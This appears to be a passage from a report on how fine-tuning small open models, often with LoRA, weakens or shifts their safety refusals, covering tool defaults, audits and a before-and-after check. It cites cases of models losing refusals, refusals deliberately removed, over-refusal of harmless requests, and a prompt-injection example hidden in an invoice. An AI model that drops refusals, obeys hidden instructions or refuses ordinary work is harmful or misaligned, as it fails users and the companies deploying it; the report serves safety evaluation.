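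LoRA's results looked even better in a follow-up that varied the rank. After five epochs of SFT on UltraFeedback at the lower learning rate, safety rose by 4.9 points at rank 4, 6.1 at rank 8 and 7.1 at rank 16. The differences between ranks were not statistically reliable.

It would be a mistake to conclude that tuning with LoRA makes models safer. Those gains are averages over four very different starting models:

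| Starting model | Safe answers before tuning | Effect of tuning, all methods together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.9% | Little change under any method |
| Gemma 7B | 92.1% | Significant fall, with losses in all 11 categories |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9% | Small average gain |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | Large swings in both directions |

Across the whole experiment, LoRA and IA³ left Qwen and Gemma close to where they started, and Llama barely changed. If the same was true in the follow-up, Mistral must have gained about 20 points to produce the average gain of 4.9 points. Mistral was also the only model without documented safety training. Imitating answers from more cautious models may have taught it to refuse, but the experiment didn't test this. Training on a retailer's chat logs probably wouldn't have the same effect.

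HEx-PHI contains only harmful requests, so a higher score could also reflect over-refusal. The researchers checked general quality on 100 ordinary prompts per dataset. That check would reveal incoherent answers, but perhaps not refusals of harmless questions, such as those about moth spray.

The overall score did not show some of the losses. Five categories changed significantly across all the models. Malware improved, while fraud, adult content, child abuse content and privacy violations got worse. Child abuse content had been the safest category before tuning, averaging 98.3%, and adult content had also scored above 90%. A company that checked only the average could miss a fall in the category that would most damage its reputation. With 30 requests per category, a single changed answer moves one model's category score by 3.3 points, so small changes in one model mean little.

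Training settings affected safety much less than the tuning method and the starting model did. Dataset, number of epochs, learning rate, and the choice between SFT and DPO had no consistent effect. Results varied less with DPO, which had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, than with SFT, which had one of 9.9.

The results were less reassuring for other kinds of data and harm. Taraghi and colleagues trained 96 more models on the programming exercises in CodeAlpaca. Overall safety fell significantly below that of the starting models, though not significantly more than in comparable runs on conversations. They also tested for social bias with questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, such as whether a boy or a girl is bad at maths. LoRA models correctly answered that nobody can tell significantly less often than their starting models did, a change that a refusal test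 would not detect.

The choice of judge probably didn't produce the pattern. GPT-4.1 re-judged 19,800 answers and ranked the methods in the same order as Llama Guard, although it labelled 15.8% of the answers from rank-4 LoRA models unsafe, while Llama Guard labelled 13.8% unsafe. Bigger limitations are that all four starting models date from 2024 or earlier, and that the researchers trained new adapters instead of testing the 49,982 already published.

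### The defaults of current tools

A company that publishes nothing still trains with software that fills in any value the company leaves blank. Documented defaults therefore provide more information about private tuning than the census can. The table lists current values from Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* and its companion pages, Unsloth's *LoRA fine-tuning Hyperparameters Guide*, and Predibase's *SFTConfig*. Unsloth is a free library like TRL, and Predibase is a hosted tuning service. Where Unsloth or Predibase recommends a starting value, the table gives that value.

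| Setting | TRL with PEFT | Unsloth | Predibase (SFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for SFT | 0.00002 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Adapter | None unless requested, then rank 8 | Rank 16 | LoRA, rank 16 |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 to 3 | 3 |
| Examples per update | 8 per chip | 16 | 16 or 32 |
| DPO | $\beta$ = 0.1, learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.000005 | Not part of SFT |
| Safety data | None; the user supplies all data | None among the settings | None among the settings |
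| Checks | Off | Optional, against overfitting | Training and validation loss |

Validation loss measures how well the model predicts examples held back from training. If the retailer holds back some of its own conversations, the loss measures how well the model has learned to talk about parcels. It can keep improving while the model stops refusing dangerous requests, because the held-back conversations, like the training data, contain no such requests.

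TRL's default learning rate of 0.00002 suits full fine-tuning, but Hugging Face suggests about 0.0001 for adapters. The short example that introduces adapters, on the same page as this advice, leaves the rate at its default, so anyone who copies it will train at a fifth of the suggested rate. For DPO, the suggested rate for adapters is about 0.00001, ten times the default of 0.000001.

Defaults also differ from published advice on which layers to adapt. By default, PEFT puts adapters on only two kinds of matrix in each layer, the query and value matrices, which belong to the part of the model that relates words to one another. Unsloth and Thinking Machines both advise covering all the main matrices, and Thinking Machines found that a higher rank does not make up for leaving layers out. The SFT example in Hugging Face's guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results uses all layers, rank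 256, one epoch and a learning rate of 0.0002. To use that recipe, a user has to override the default for each of these settings.

TRL automatically applies the starting model's chat template, the pattern of markers that shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends, when a company stores its data as conversations. If the company stores the same conversations as plain text, the model trains on them without the markers used in its earlier training. Taraghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which the choice of template affected safety after tuning, so the file format could affect safety too.

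Oumi, another open toolkit, has the same LoRA defaults as PEFT, and EasyDeL's DPO example uses the same $\beta$, learning rate and number of epochs as TRL. This agreement is weak evidence that the values are good, since one project may have copied another.

Recommended settings also change over time. An earlier version of Unsloth's *LoRA Hyperparameters Guide* listed a typical learning rate range of 0.00005 to 0.0001, while the current version lists 0.000005 to 0.0002. A company that records only that it "used the recommended settings" may be unable to work out later what they were.

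### A worked run on 5,000 support conversations

Suppose the retailer uses TRL to tune the chat version of Llama 3 8B on 5,000 support conversations. An engineer trains a LoRA adapter with a rank of 16 and a batch size (the number of conversations per update) of 16, having read that these values are sensible, and leaves every other setting at its default.

Dividing 5,000 conversations into batches of 16 gives 312 full batches, with eight left over. TRL keeps the incomplete batch, so each epoch takes 313 steps and three epochs take 939.

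For a weight matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapter's size as a share of the matrix is:

$$\frac{r(d+k)}{dk}$$

The query matrices in this model are 4,096 by 4,096, so a rank-16 adapter trains 0.8% as many numbers as each matrix contains, as in the earlier LoRA example. For the value matrices, which are only 1,024 by 4,096, the share is 1.95%. Over the model's 32 layers, these adapters have about 6.8 million trained numbers, less than 0.1% of the model's total. Adapters on all seven main matrices in each layer would have about 42 million. Even the smaller adapter can change every entry in the matrices it covers, because the product of its two thin matrices is as large as the original. The small percentage reflects the resources needed for training and does not limit how much the chatbot's behaviour can change.

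| Choice | Value in this run | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3 8B, chat version | Retailer |
| Data | 5,000 conversations | Retailer |
| Batch size | 16 | Retailer |
| Rank | 16 | Retailer |
| Epochs | 3 | Default |
| Scaling constant $\alpha$ | 8 | Default |
| Dropout | 0 | Default |
| Matrices with adapters | Query and value | Default |
| Learning rate | 0.00002, falling steadily to zero | Default |
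| Length limit | First 1,024 tokens of each conversation | Default |
| Text to imitate | Both sides of the conversation | Default for this file format |
| Chat template | The starting model's own | Default |
| Testing during training | None | Default |
| Examples of refusals | None | Nobody |
| Safety comparison with the starting model | None | Nobody |

An engineer who raises the rank to 16 but leaves $\alpha$ at its default of 8 may not expect this to halve the adapter's scaling factor, $\alpha/r$, from 1 to 0.5. Unsloth advises keeping the factor at 1 or above, and neither toolkit recommends this combination of settings.

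The length limit cuts off the end of any conversation longer than 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 English words. Support agents often solve the customer's problem at the end of a conversation. The model would therefore train on the early steps of the longest and most difficult cases, such as asking for an order number, without seeing how the agent settled the complaint.

The model also learns to write the customers' messages, because TRL counts every token towards the loss when the data is in the usual conversational format, unless the engineer switches on a setting that limits training to the assistant's replies. If the engineer had instead stored each example as a prompt and a completion, TRL would have trained on the completion alone. Unsloth advises training only on the assistant's replies and cites research in which this raised accuracy by about a percentage point.

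None of this would stop the run. The displayed loss would fall over 939 steps, and with the finished adapter the model would probably answer questions about parcels somewhat better than before.

### Whether the defaults are a problem

Without defaults, people often have to guess at settings. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Which parameters to use for fine-tuning Llama-2-7b?*, a user with about 4,000 examples, close to the retailer's 5,000, was "a bit lost" over rank, $\alpha$, dropout, layers and learning rate after reading the standard documentation. IBM's *Parameters for tuning foundation models* lists permitted learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.5, a 50,000-fold range, and up to 50 epochs. The range covers more than one tuning method, but somebody choosing blindly within it could easily ruin a model. Predibase sensibly tells its customers to start with its defaults.

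Like companies that accept the defaults, specialists mostly don't tune their settings. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA. Researchers reported results at one fixed learning rate in 46 of the papers, and varied learning rate, batch size and rank together in only one.

Lee and colleagues then compared plain LoRA with nine of the improved versions on models from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate for each method. At their best rates, all ten methods performed within 1–2% of one another. On a small Qwen model trained for mathematics, the gap between best and worst was 0.84%. But the best rates themselves were quite different for several methods, and those for LoRA and a variant called PiSSA differed by about a factor of ten.

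The explanation comes from how training works. At each step $t$, basic gradient descent moves the parameters $\theta$ against the gradient $g$, by an amount that the learning rate $\eta$ controls:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g(\theta_t),\qquad \eta^{*}\propto\frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}(H)}$$

$H$ describes how the loss curves around the current parameters, and $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ is the sharpest curvature. A step that overshoots the minimum when the curvature is high barely makes progress when it is low, so the best learning rate $\eta^{*}$ is smaller when the curvature is higher. The curvature depends on the model, the data and the tuning method, so no single default learning rate can be best for everyone.

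For the retailer, this suggests that plain LoRA is good enough, and that spending an afternoon trying three or four learning rates would help more than using a more sophisticated adapter. It also suggests that a default suited to ordinary LoRA training will work tolerably well for many companies. Unsloth and Predibase use 0.0002, as does Hugging Face's guide to the Thinking Machines results. TRL's default is a tenth of that, and three epochs at the lower rate may well leave an adapter undertrained. Adding epochs may not fix this, since Raschka warns in *Practical Tips for Finetuning LLMs Using LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation)* that repeated passes through the same data often make results worse.

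Lee and colleagues measured task performance, not refusals. Taraghi and colleagues measured safety and found no consistent difference between two learning rates that were fifty-fold apart. That result calls for some caution because they excluded models that crashed, which had mostly trained at high rates or with particular combinations of method and data. A very high rate may therefore break a model altogether. On this evidence, better settings in the configuration file would improve the retailer's chatbot at its tasks but do little to protect its refusals.

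The last two rows of the worked example are the more serious problem. A bad learning rate makes the chatbot answer badly, and eventually somebody complains. But the company may not notice that the model has stopped refusing dangerous requests until a customer makes one. The figures TRL reports during training, such as loss, token accuracy and learning rate, would not change noticeably if this happened.

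Testing for that would take little work. HEx-PHI has 330 harmful requests, and XSTest adds 250 harmless ones that resemble them. Running both sets on the starting and tuned models would produce 1,160 short answers, while the training run processes 15,000 conversations. A free guard model can label the answers to the harmful requests, and one person could read the refusals of harmless ones in about an hour. A toolkit could run the comparison automatically at the end of every job and let experts switch it off. Hosted services could do the same, since they already hold both models. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* lists fine-tuning and evaluation as separate products, so a customer who buys only fine-tuning has to remember to arrange the evaluation.

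## What tuning does to safety: audits and experiments

Researchers have known for three years that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tuned two chat models on three public collections of everyday instructions with answers. Alpaca has 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model, Dolly has about 15,000 that people wrote, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. Before and after tuning, each model answered the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a test set the team built for this study. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share that got a 5.

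| Starting model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Training lasted one epoch and, for Llama, followed the officially recommended settings. The researchers used the same system prompt, or standing instructions, before and after fine-tuning, so a change of prompt can't explain the rise. The damage varied by category, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the weakest. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse. The paper also shows that people can deliberately undo a model's safety training cheaply.

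A retailer choosing a starting model in late 2026 would not pick either of these two models. The figures prove that the effect exists, but they are a poor estimate of its size today.

### An audit of published models

In November 2026, *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) reported on models that other people had tuned and published on Hugging Face. The two researchers, from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), first examined what the publishers disclosed. They collected 2,688 tuned versions of four popular small models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They searched the models' descriptions for words about tuning and safety, then had a language model judge what each matching description documented. They did the same for versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

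| | 1–2B models | Llama 8B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned versions collected | 2,688 | 3,353 | 132 |
| Usable descriptions | 1,298 | 2,322 | 114 |
| Descriptions that give the task | 1,067 | 1,878 | 101 |
| Descriptions that give the training method | 1,060 | 2,085 | 105 |
| Descriptions that name the training data | 362 | 815 | 57 |
| Descriptions that mention safety | 147 | 324 | 12 |

Of the small models, 5.5% came with a description that mentioned safety, compared with 9.7% of the 8B group and 9.1% of the 27B group. Only 65 of the small models documented all four points.

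Even these figures probably overstate how many publishers tested for safety, because a description counted if it mentioned any safety-related purpose or measure, including deliberate removal of the model's refusals. But some publishers may have run tests without writing about them. Like the earlier counts from Hugging Face, this one covers public uploads, not firms.

Han and Takahashi then chose 20 models and compared them with their starting models on 15 public benchmarks. They combined the results into four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The table shows the average change in points.

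| Group | Models | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen 1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama 8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen 27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

The small Llama group lost 4.9 points on safety and 9.5 on general ability. The small Qwen group's safety score did not fall, but its score for accepting harmless requests dropped from 46.4 to 26.3. If a retailer deployed such a model, the model could refuse to answer customers' questions about moth spray.

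The averages need careful interpretation because the researchers hand-picked the models for variety. The set includes models that their publishers deliberately made unsafe, and filter models that normally judge other people's text. One of the eight models in the small Llama group is the raw model from before Meta's safety training, so it had no trained refusals to lose. Without it, the group's average loss on safety falls from 4.9 points to 3.1, and its average loss on cyberattacks falls from 4.8 to 0.6.

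Individual models' safety scores also moved in opposite directions. In the small Qwen group, a model tuned for competitive programming lost 13.5 points on safety, while one tuned to use software tools gained 18.5. The tool-using model also lost 29.7 points on harmless requests, so it had probably become more likely to refuse requests in general.

Some of the scores are hard to believe. The small Llama model whose publisher had deliberately removed its refusals lost only 1.9 points on safety, while another, trained on a content-safety dataset, lost 14.2. Measurement error may account for part of this. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Every model also ran under the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests, whereas a company would write its own. The small Llama starting model scored only 16.9 out of 100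 on general ability, which leaves little room to measure a decline. Han and Takahashi treat the sizes of the changes as a rough indication.

### Why the results conflict

Qi and colleagues found large losses of safety, the NICT audit found mixed effects, and Taraghi and colleagues found an average change too small to distinguish from chance. The studies differ in many ways at once, but researchers have begun to isolate some of the causes of the differing results.

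A tuned model's safety score depends partly on chance in training. Training software uses random numbers, for example to shuffle the examples, and a setting called the seed determines those numbers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned a small Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the seed. They tested each model on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and measured the share it fulfilled. After four epochs, the same recipe could give a score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 fulfilled requests.

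Luck also enters when the model answers. A chatbot usually picks each token at random, with probabilities that depend on a setting called temperature:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for token $i$, $p_i$ is the chance of picking that token, and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose a model can begin its reply to a dangerous question in only two ways, with a refusal or with an answer, and at a temperature of 1 it refuses 90 times in 100. At 0.7 it refuses about 96 times in 100. At 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, it refuses every time. A test at temperature 0 would therefore record only refusals, while about four in 100 customers who asked the question at 0.7 would get an answer.

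When Fraser and colleagues repeatedly asked the same tuned model for abuse aimed at foreign students, it scolded the user on one attempt and wrote the abuse on another. On average, their Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, while temperature made no clear difference to their Mistral models.

The strength of the training may matter too. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters for a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,000 harmless English examples. The model fulfilled 30.2% of the requests in SORRY-Bench before tuning, 44.1% after tuning with the adapter's scaling factor, $\alpha/r$, set to 2, and 65.5% with it set to 8. Taraghi and colleagues, however, found no consistent effect from the settings they varied. In the worked run on 5,000 support conversations,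 the engineer accidentally used a factor of 0.5, and the default learning rate was also lower than in the Hawkins experiment. That mistake may have protected the chatbot's refusals but taught it less about parcels.

The content of the data probably affects safety more than the mechanics of training do. Fraser and colleagues had the small Llama model answer the questions in Dolly and Alpaca, then trained it on its own answers. It lost far less safety than when it was trained on the original answers. Something unfamiliar in the content or format of the original answers seems to have caused most of the loss.

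A retailer's chat logs would be unfamiliar to the starting model in the same way, because human agents wrote them in the shop's style. The retailer could ask that model to rewrite the replies before training on them, but the experiment didn't cover data of that kind. Training on text from a language model isn't always safe, either. Hawkins and colleagues generated their 1,000 examples with Google's Gemini, and Google's Gemma model still became much less safe after training on them.

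*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether tuning does more harm when the new data resembles the upstream developer's safety data. Developers don't publish their full safety training, so the researchers built their own. They taught raw Llama 2 models to hold a conversation and trained them on 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. For some models they chose the examples most similar to the later tuning task, and for others the least similar. They measured similarity by comparing a model's internal representations of the texts.

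The tasks included SAMSum, a collection of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries, which is fairly close to what a support department might want. After tuning on it, a 13-billion-parameter model with similar safety data gave harmful answers to 80.33% of the test requests, compared with 70.00% for a model with dissimilar safety data. The 10.33-point gap was the largest for any harmless task, and the others ranged from about 3 to 9 points. Part of the gap probably existed before tuning, when models with similar safety data averaged 16.67% and those with dissimilar data averaged 10.33%.

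Similarity therefore seems to matter much less than the tuning itself, which raised the rate by tens of points in both cases. The rates are probably higher than they would be for a commercial model, because the experiment's own safety training was limited. A downstream company without access to the real safety data could make little use of the result.

Language can make a larger difference. Hawkins and colleagues translated their 1,000 examples into eight other languages, tuned six small models on each version, and tested 357 models, counting repeats and the originals. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model tuned in English behaved almost the same as before when tested in English, but after tuning in Portuguese it fulfilled four times as many unsafe requests in Portuguese as before. A company tuning the model in Portuguese would have missed this increase if it had relied on published English results.

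Other models reacted differently. A small Llama model fulfilled 34.5% of the English requests before tuning, 38.4% after tuning in English and 50.5% after tuning in Hindi. The smallest Qwen model's rate fell from 83.2% to 36.5% after tuning in Hindi, but the model also became worse at complying with ordinary requests, so the drop may reflect lost ability rather than improved safety. Across the six starting models, changes in general ability did not consistently track changes in safety.

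### Comparing models that do the job equally well

A model that has barely learned its new task may look safe only because it has barely changed. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should measure a model's safety only after tuning it to do its job well. The team used tasks with checkable answers, tried several adapter settings, and kept the version with the highest accuracy, as a company would. Each model then answered 1,840 unsafe questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe.

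| Starting model | Before tuning | School maths | Science with reasoning | Multiple choice | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama 8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

For maths and science, the rate never rose by more than two points, and for Qwen 4B it fell sharply. These results are much milder than those from 2023, and the starting models and narrow tasks are closer to what a company would use now. The two alarming figures for multiple choice are mostly a measurement error. The training answers were single letters, so the Qwen models also answered safety questions with single letters, and Llama Guard labelled many of those meaningless replies unsafe.

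The choice of judge may also explain why studies disagree about how longer training affects safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues generally saw safety get worse in the first two epochs and then recover, whereas Fraser and colleagues saw harm rise or stay high through the fifth. But Fraser's team measured harm by counting fulfilled requests, and a model can fulfil a request harmlessly. Asked for political insults to use at a family dinner, one of their models produced a mild remark about the economy, and the judge marked the request as fulfilled. In a small Llama model tuned on Alpaca, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that fulfilled requests rose between the first and fifth epochs while unsafe answers fell.

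Whether tuning appears to make a model safer can also depend on the test questions. After the maths training, Llama 8B was safer than its starting model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a different set of clearly harmful requests.

The results for SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a finished adapter to preserve safe behaviour, show most clearly why safety should be compared at equal capability. On the maths task, Llama 8B with an ordinary adapter got 68.5% of answers right and gave unsafe answers 6.9% of the time. The safest SafeLoRA version cut unsafe answers to 2.5%, but its accuracy was 49.7%, only slightly above the untuned model's 45.9%. That comparison overstates SafeLoRA's advantage, because this version lost most of the benefit of tuning. Another SafeLoRA version was about as accurate as the ordinary adapter, at 67.8%, and still safer, with 3.2% unsafe answers.

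### A minimal before-and-after check

The retailer only needs to know whether the model it is about to release is less safe than the one it downloaded, so it doesn't have to settle these disputes. A company can test just the file it will release, without repeating the training with several seeds as researchers must when they judge a recipe. It does have to test again after every retraining, because the same recipe may produce a different result.

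| Part of the check | Minimal choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Models | The starting model and the exact version for release | Separates a regression from a weakness that was already there |
| Harmful requests | HEx-PHI | Shows lost refusals |
| Harmless requests | The 250 safe prompts in XSTest | Shows over-refusal |
| Ordinary work | Support questions held back from training | Shows whether the tuning was worth doing |
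| System prompt | The product's own, for both models | Keeps the comparison fair |
| Language | Every language the product supports | English results may not carry over |
| Temperature | The product's own, with several answers per request | Catches answers that appear only sometimes |
| Judging | A guard model, then a person who reads every changed verdict | Catches nonsense and mislabelled answers |

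With five answers to each safety request, the two models would produce 5,800 answers per language.

The system prompt needs particular care. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that tuning a model without a safety prompt and then adding one in use greatly reduced the loss of safety, and sometimes prevented it. This precaution is easy to take, but it can also distort a test. If the retailer tested the starting model without a prompt and the tuned model with a safety prompt, the prompt could hide the damage from tuning. Testing the tuned model again without any prompt would show how much of the chatbot's safety depends on the prompt, which a colleague might later edit.

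The comparison itself is simple. In this invented result, each model has given one answer to each of the 330 harmful requests:

| | Tuned model refuses | Tuned model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting model refuses** | 290 | 22 |
| **Starting model answers** | 6 | 12 |

The starting model answered 18 requests, or 5.5%, and the tuned model answered 34, or 10.3%. The 302 requests with the same outcome reveal nothing about the effect of tuning. If tuning had made no difference, the other 28 should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. A standard test for this kind of paired result, McNemar's test, uses the number of changes in each direction, $b$ and $c$:

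$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(22-6)^2}{22+6}\approx 9.1$$

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about one time in 20, so the retailer should treat this as a real loss. If the split were 16 to 12, the value would be 0.6, which would be no evidence of a loss.

Somebody should then read the 22 newly answered requests. The retailer may decide to go ahead if most are vague replies to mild questions, but if five give working instructions for fraud, the average hardly matters. It helps to decide before the test how large a loss of safety would stop the release, because a team with a finished chatbot and a launch date will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

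### Repairing a loss

The obvious fix is to mix refusals into the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250 safety examples reduced the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 500 reduced it to 19.7%. Adding 1,000 didn't reduce it further. The rate was 22.1%, still well above the original model's 5.5%.

Adding safety examples to the tuning data may work better for a narrow task. Hsiung and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model that had received their fullest safety training. Making safety examples 3% of the data cut the rate of harmful answers from 29.67% to 2.67% when the model was tuned on chat summaries, but only from 32.33% to 21.67% when it was tuned on Alpaca's general instructions. A retailer's logs are closer to the chat summaries, which is encouraging, though the result comes from one starting model.

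Han and Takahashi tested an add-on that strengthens refusals in a finished model without further training. It raised the small Llama group's safety score by 8.5 points but lowered the Qwen 27B group's score for accepting harmless requests by 7.6 points. After any repair, the retailer should therefore repeat the whole check, including the harmless requests.

### What the check misses in a narrow product

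Suppose the retailer also tunes a model that sorts incoming emails into "refund", "repair" and "other". It might reply "other" to all 330 requests in HEx-PHI. A guard model could label those replies safe or unsafe more or less at random, as Llama Guard did with the single letters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring whether the answers are coherent, and rewriting the safety questions in the format of the product's own task. For the email sorter, a useful test might be to send it a message in which a customer threatens suicide and see whether it passes the message to a person or files it under "other".

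The standard test requests work on the support chatbot because it writes full sentences, but they cover few of the ways it could hurt somebody. It might tell a customer that a recalled heater is safe to use, or repeat another customer's address from the training logs. Public refusal tests contain nothing about the retailer's recall notices, so the company has to write those questions itself. Its support staff probably know best what to ask.

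Testing the model alone also leaves out the rest of the product. The live chatbot may receive documents from a search system, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite research in which such documents changed a model's safety. If the chatbot can issue refunds, it may send money to the wrong person while writing a polite, harmless-looking reply, so testers would have to check the order system as well as the text. They would also need some long conversations, since they can't learn from single requests whether the chatbot gives in when a customer keeps asking.

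### Whether refusals matter for an internal tool

A company might reply that refusal benchmarks have little to do with its product. If ten accountants use a tuned model to summarise invoices, they are unlikely to ask how to make poison, and anyone who wanted to know could use another model. The company also knows who its users are and can discipline them. Over-refusal may be the bigger problem, for instance if the model refuses to summarise an invoice for pesticides. Hawkins and colleagues limit their advice on testing to products whose users could raise safety-relevant topics.

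This position is reasonable when trusted people supply everything the model reads, but weaker when outsiders supply some of the text. A supplier could hide text in an invoice telling the model to approve the payment, and the accountants might never see it. Researchers call this prompt injection, and it is one of the five tests in Han and Takahashi's safety score. Tuning could make a model better or worse at ignoring such instructions, and testing it on a standard list of harmful questions would not show which.

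Companies also tend to extend internal tools to new users. A summariser that works well for accountants may be added to the customer portal a year later, after the engineer who tuned it has left. If the company has only a day for testing, it should spend most of that day on accuracy, over-refusal and hidden instructions. But it should keep a copy of the starting model and the settings so somebody can run the full comparison before customers get access.

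## Cursor: a coding model built on Kimi K2.5

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent that can edit files, run commands and search a codebase. Its maker, Anysphere, which is usually called Cursor too, launched a coding model called Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model* (2026), the editor had more than a million daily users, and investors had valued the company at $29.3 billion. Cursor did not mention at launch that it had started from another company's model, but it has since published far more about its tuning than an ordinary firm would.

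### How the starting model became public

In its announcement, excerpted in *How Good is Cursor's Composer 2?*, Cursor credited the improvement to its "first continued pretraining", which it said provided "a far stronger base" for RL. A reader could easily have assumed that the base was Cursor's own.

Within hours, a developer who posts as Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a program on a local computer and read the requests. As VentureBeat reports, one contained the model name `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the name, "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, "0317" is probably 17 March, and "fast" matches the quicker, more expensive version of Composer 2. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again.

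Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection the same day. Co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission a mistake, and the company promised to name the base model next time. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor named the base model, as promised, when it released Composer 2.5. Rush thanks the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*.

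The discovery depended on a revealing name in the network traffic of Cursor, which a million programmers use. A shopper who inspected the traffic from the retailer's chatbot would probably see only the address of the retailer's own server.

### What the Kimi K2.5 licence requires

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. A reader quotes the modification in a Hacker News thread, *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. A company must "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 on the user interface of any commercial product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The requirement also covers derivative works. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the same clause from the Kimi K2 licence and notes that the Kimi K3 licence goes further.

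Cursor was well over the revenue limit. Its annualized revenue reached $2 billion by February 2026, or about $167 million a month, and IDC (2026) puts it near $2.6 billion for June. On an ordinary reading of the license, the editor should have displayed the model's name, and a credit in a blog post would not be enough.

Moonshot could have agreed different terms as part of the partnership, but the contract isn't public. Moonshot's statement makes a dispute with Cursor unlikely, but doesn't establish whether the display clause ever applied.

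The clause would apply to a retailer with online sales above $20 million a month if the "product" is the whole online shop, but not if it is only the chatbot, which earns nothing directly. The clause concerns credit and doesn't require companies to test a tuned model or publish how it behaves.

### What Fireworks did

Fireworks gave Cursor access to the weights and also helped with RL training. RL needs one set of machines to update the model and another to run it while it attempts tasks. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, explains that Cursor updated the model itself and had Fireworks run it, so that Cursor's engineers could concentrate on training. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks also spent several months helping at Cursor.

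After every training step, Cursor had to send the new weights to clusters in other parts of the world. The full model is about a terabyte, but each step changes only some of the weights. Sending just the changes could cut the transfer to about a twentieth of that size, and the clusters usually had the new version within a minute.

This is an unusually large example of the reliance on outside partners that Menlo found among companies that tune.

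### Choosing between three open models

In the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the Cursor Research Team describes how it compared three open-weight models before training.

| Test | DeepSeek V3.2 | Kimi K2.5 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code libraries, correct answers | 68.9% | 83.2% | 79.2% |
| Reconstructing a file after many edits, average error in characters | 66 | 86 | 92 |
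| Predicting Cursor's private code, total error in millions | 11.75 | 13.81 | 14.11 |

Lower is better in the last two rows, so DeepSeek scored best on two of the three tests. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 because it performed well overall and ran efficiently on the company's systems. The team ignored tests of agent skills because RL would change those skills. The published criteria do not include safety.

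The third test, which measures how well each candidate predicts private text, would suit an ordinary firm. It requires no labelled examples, and the retailer's internal manuals, like Cursor's private code, can't have been in any candidate's training data.

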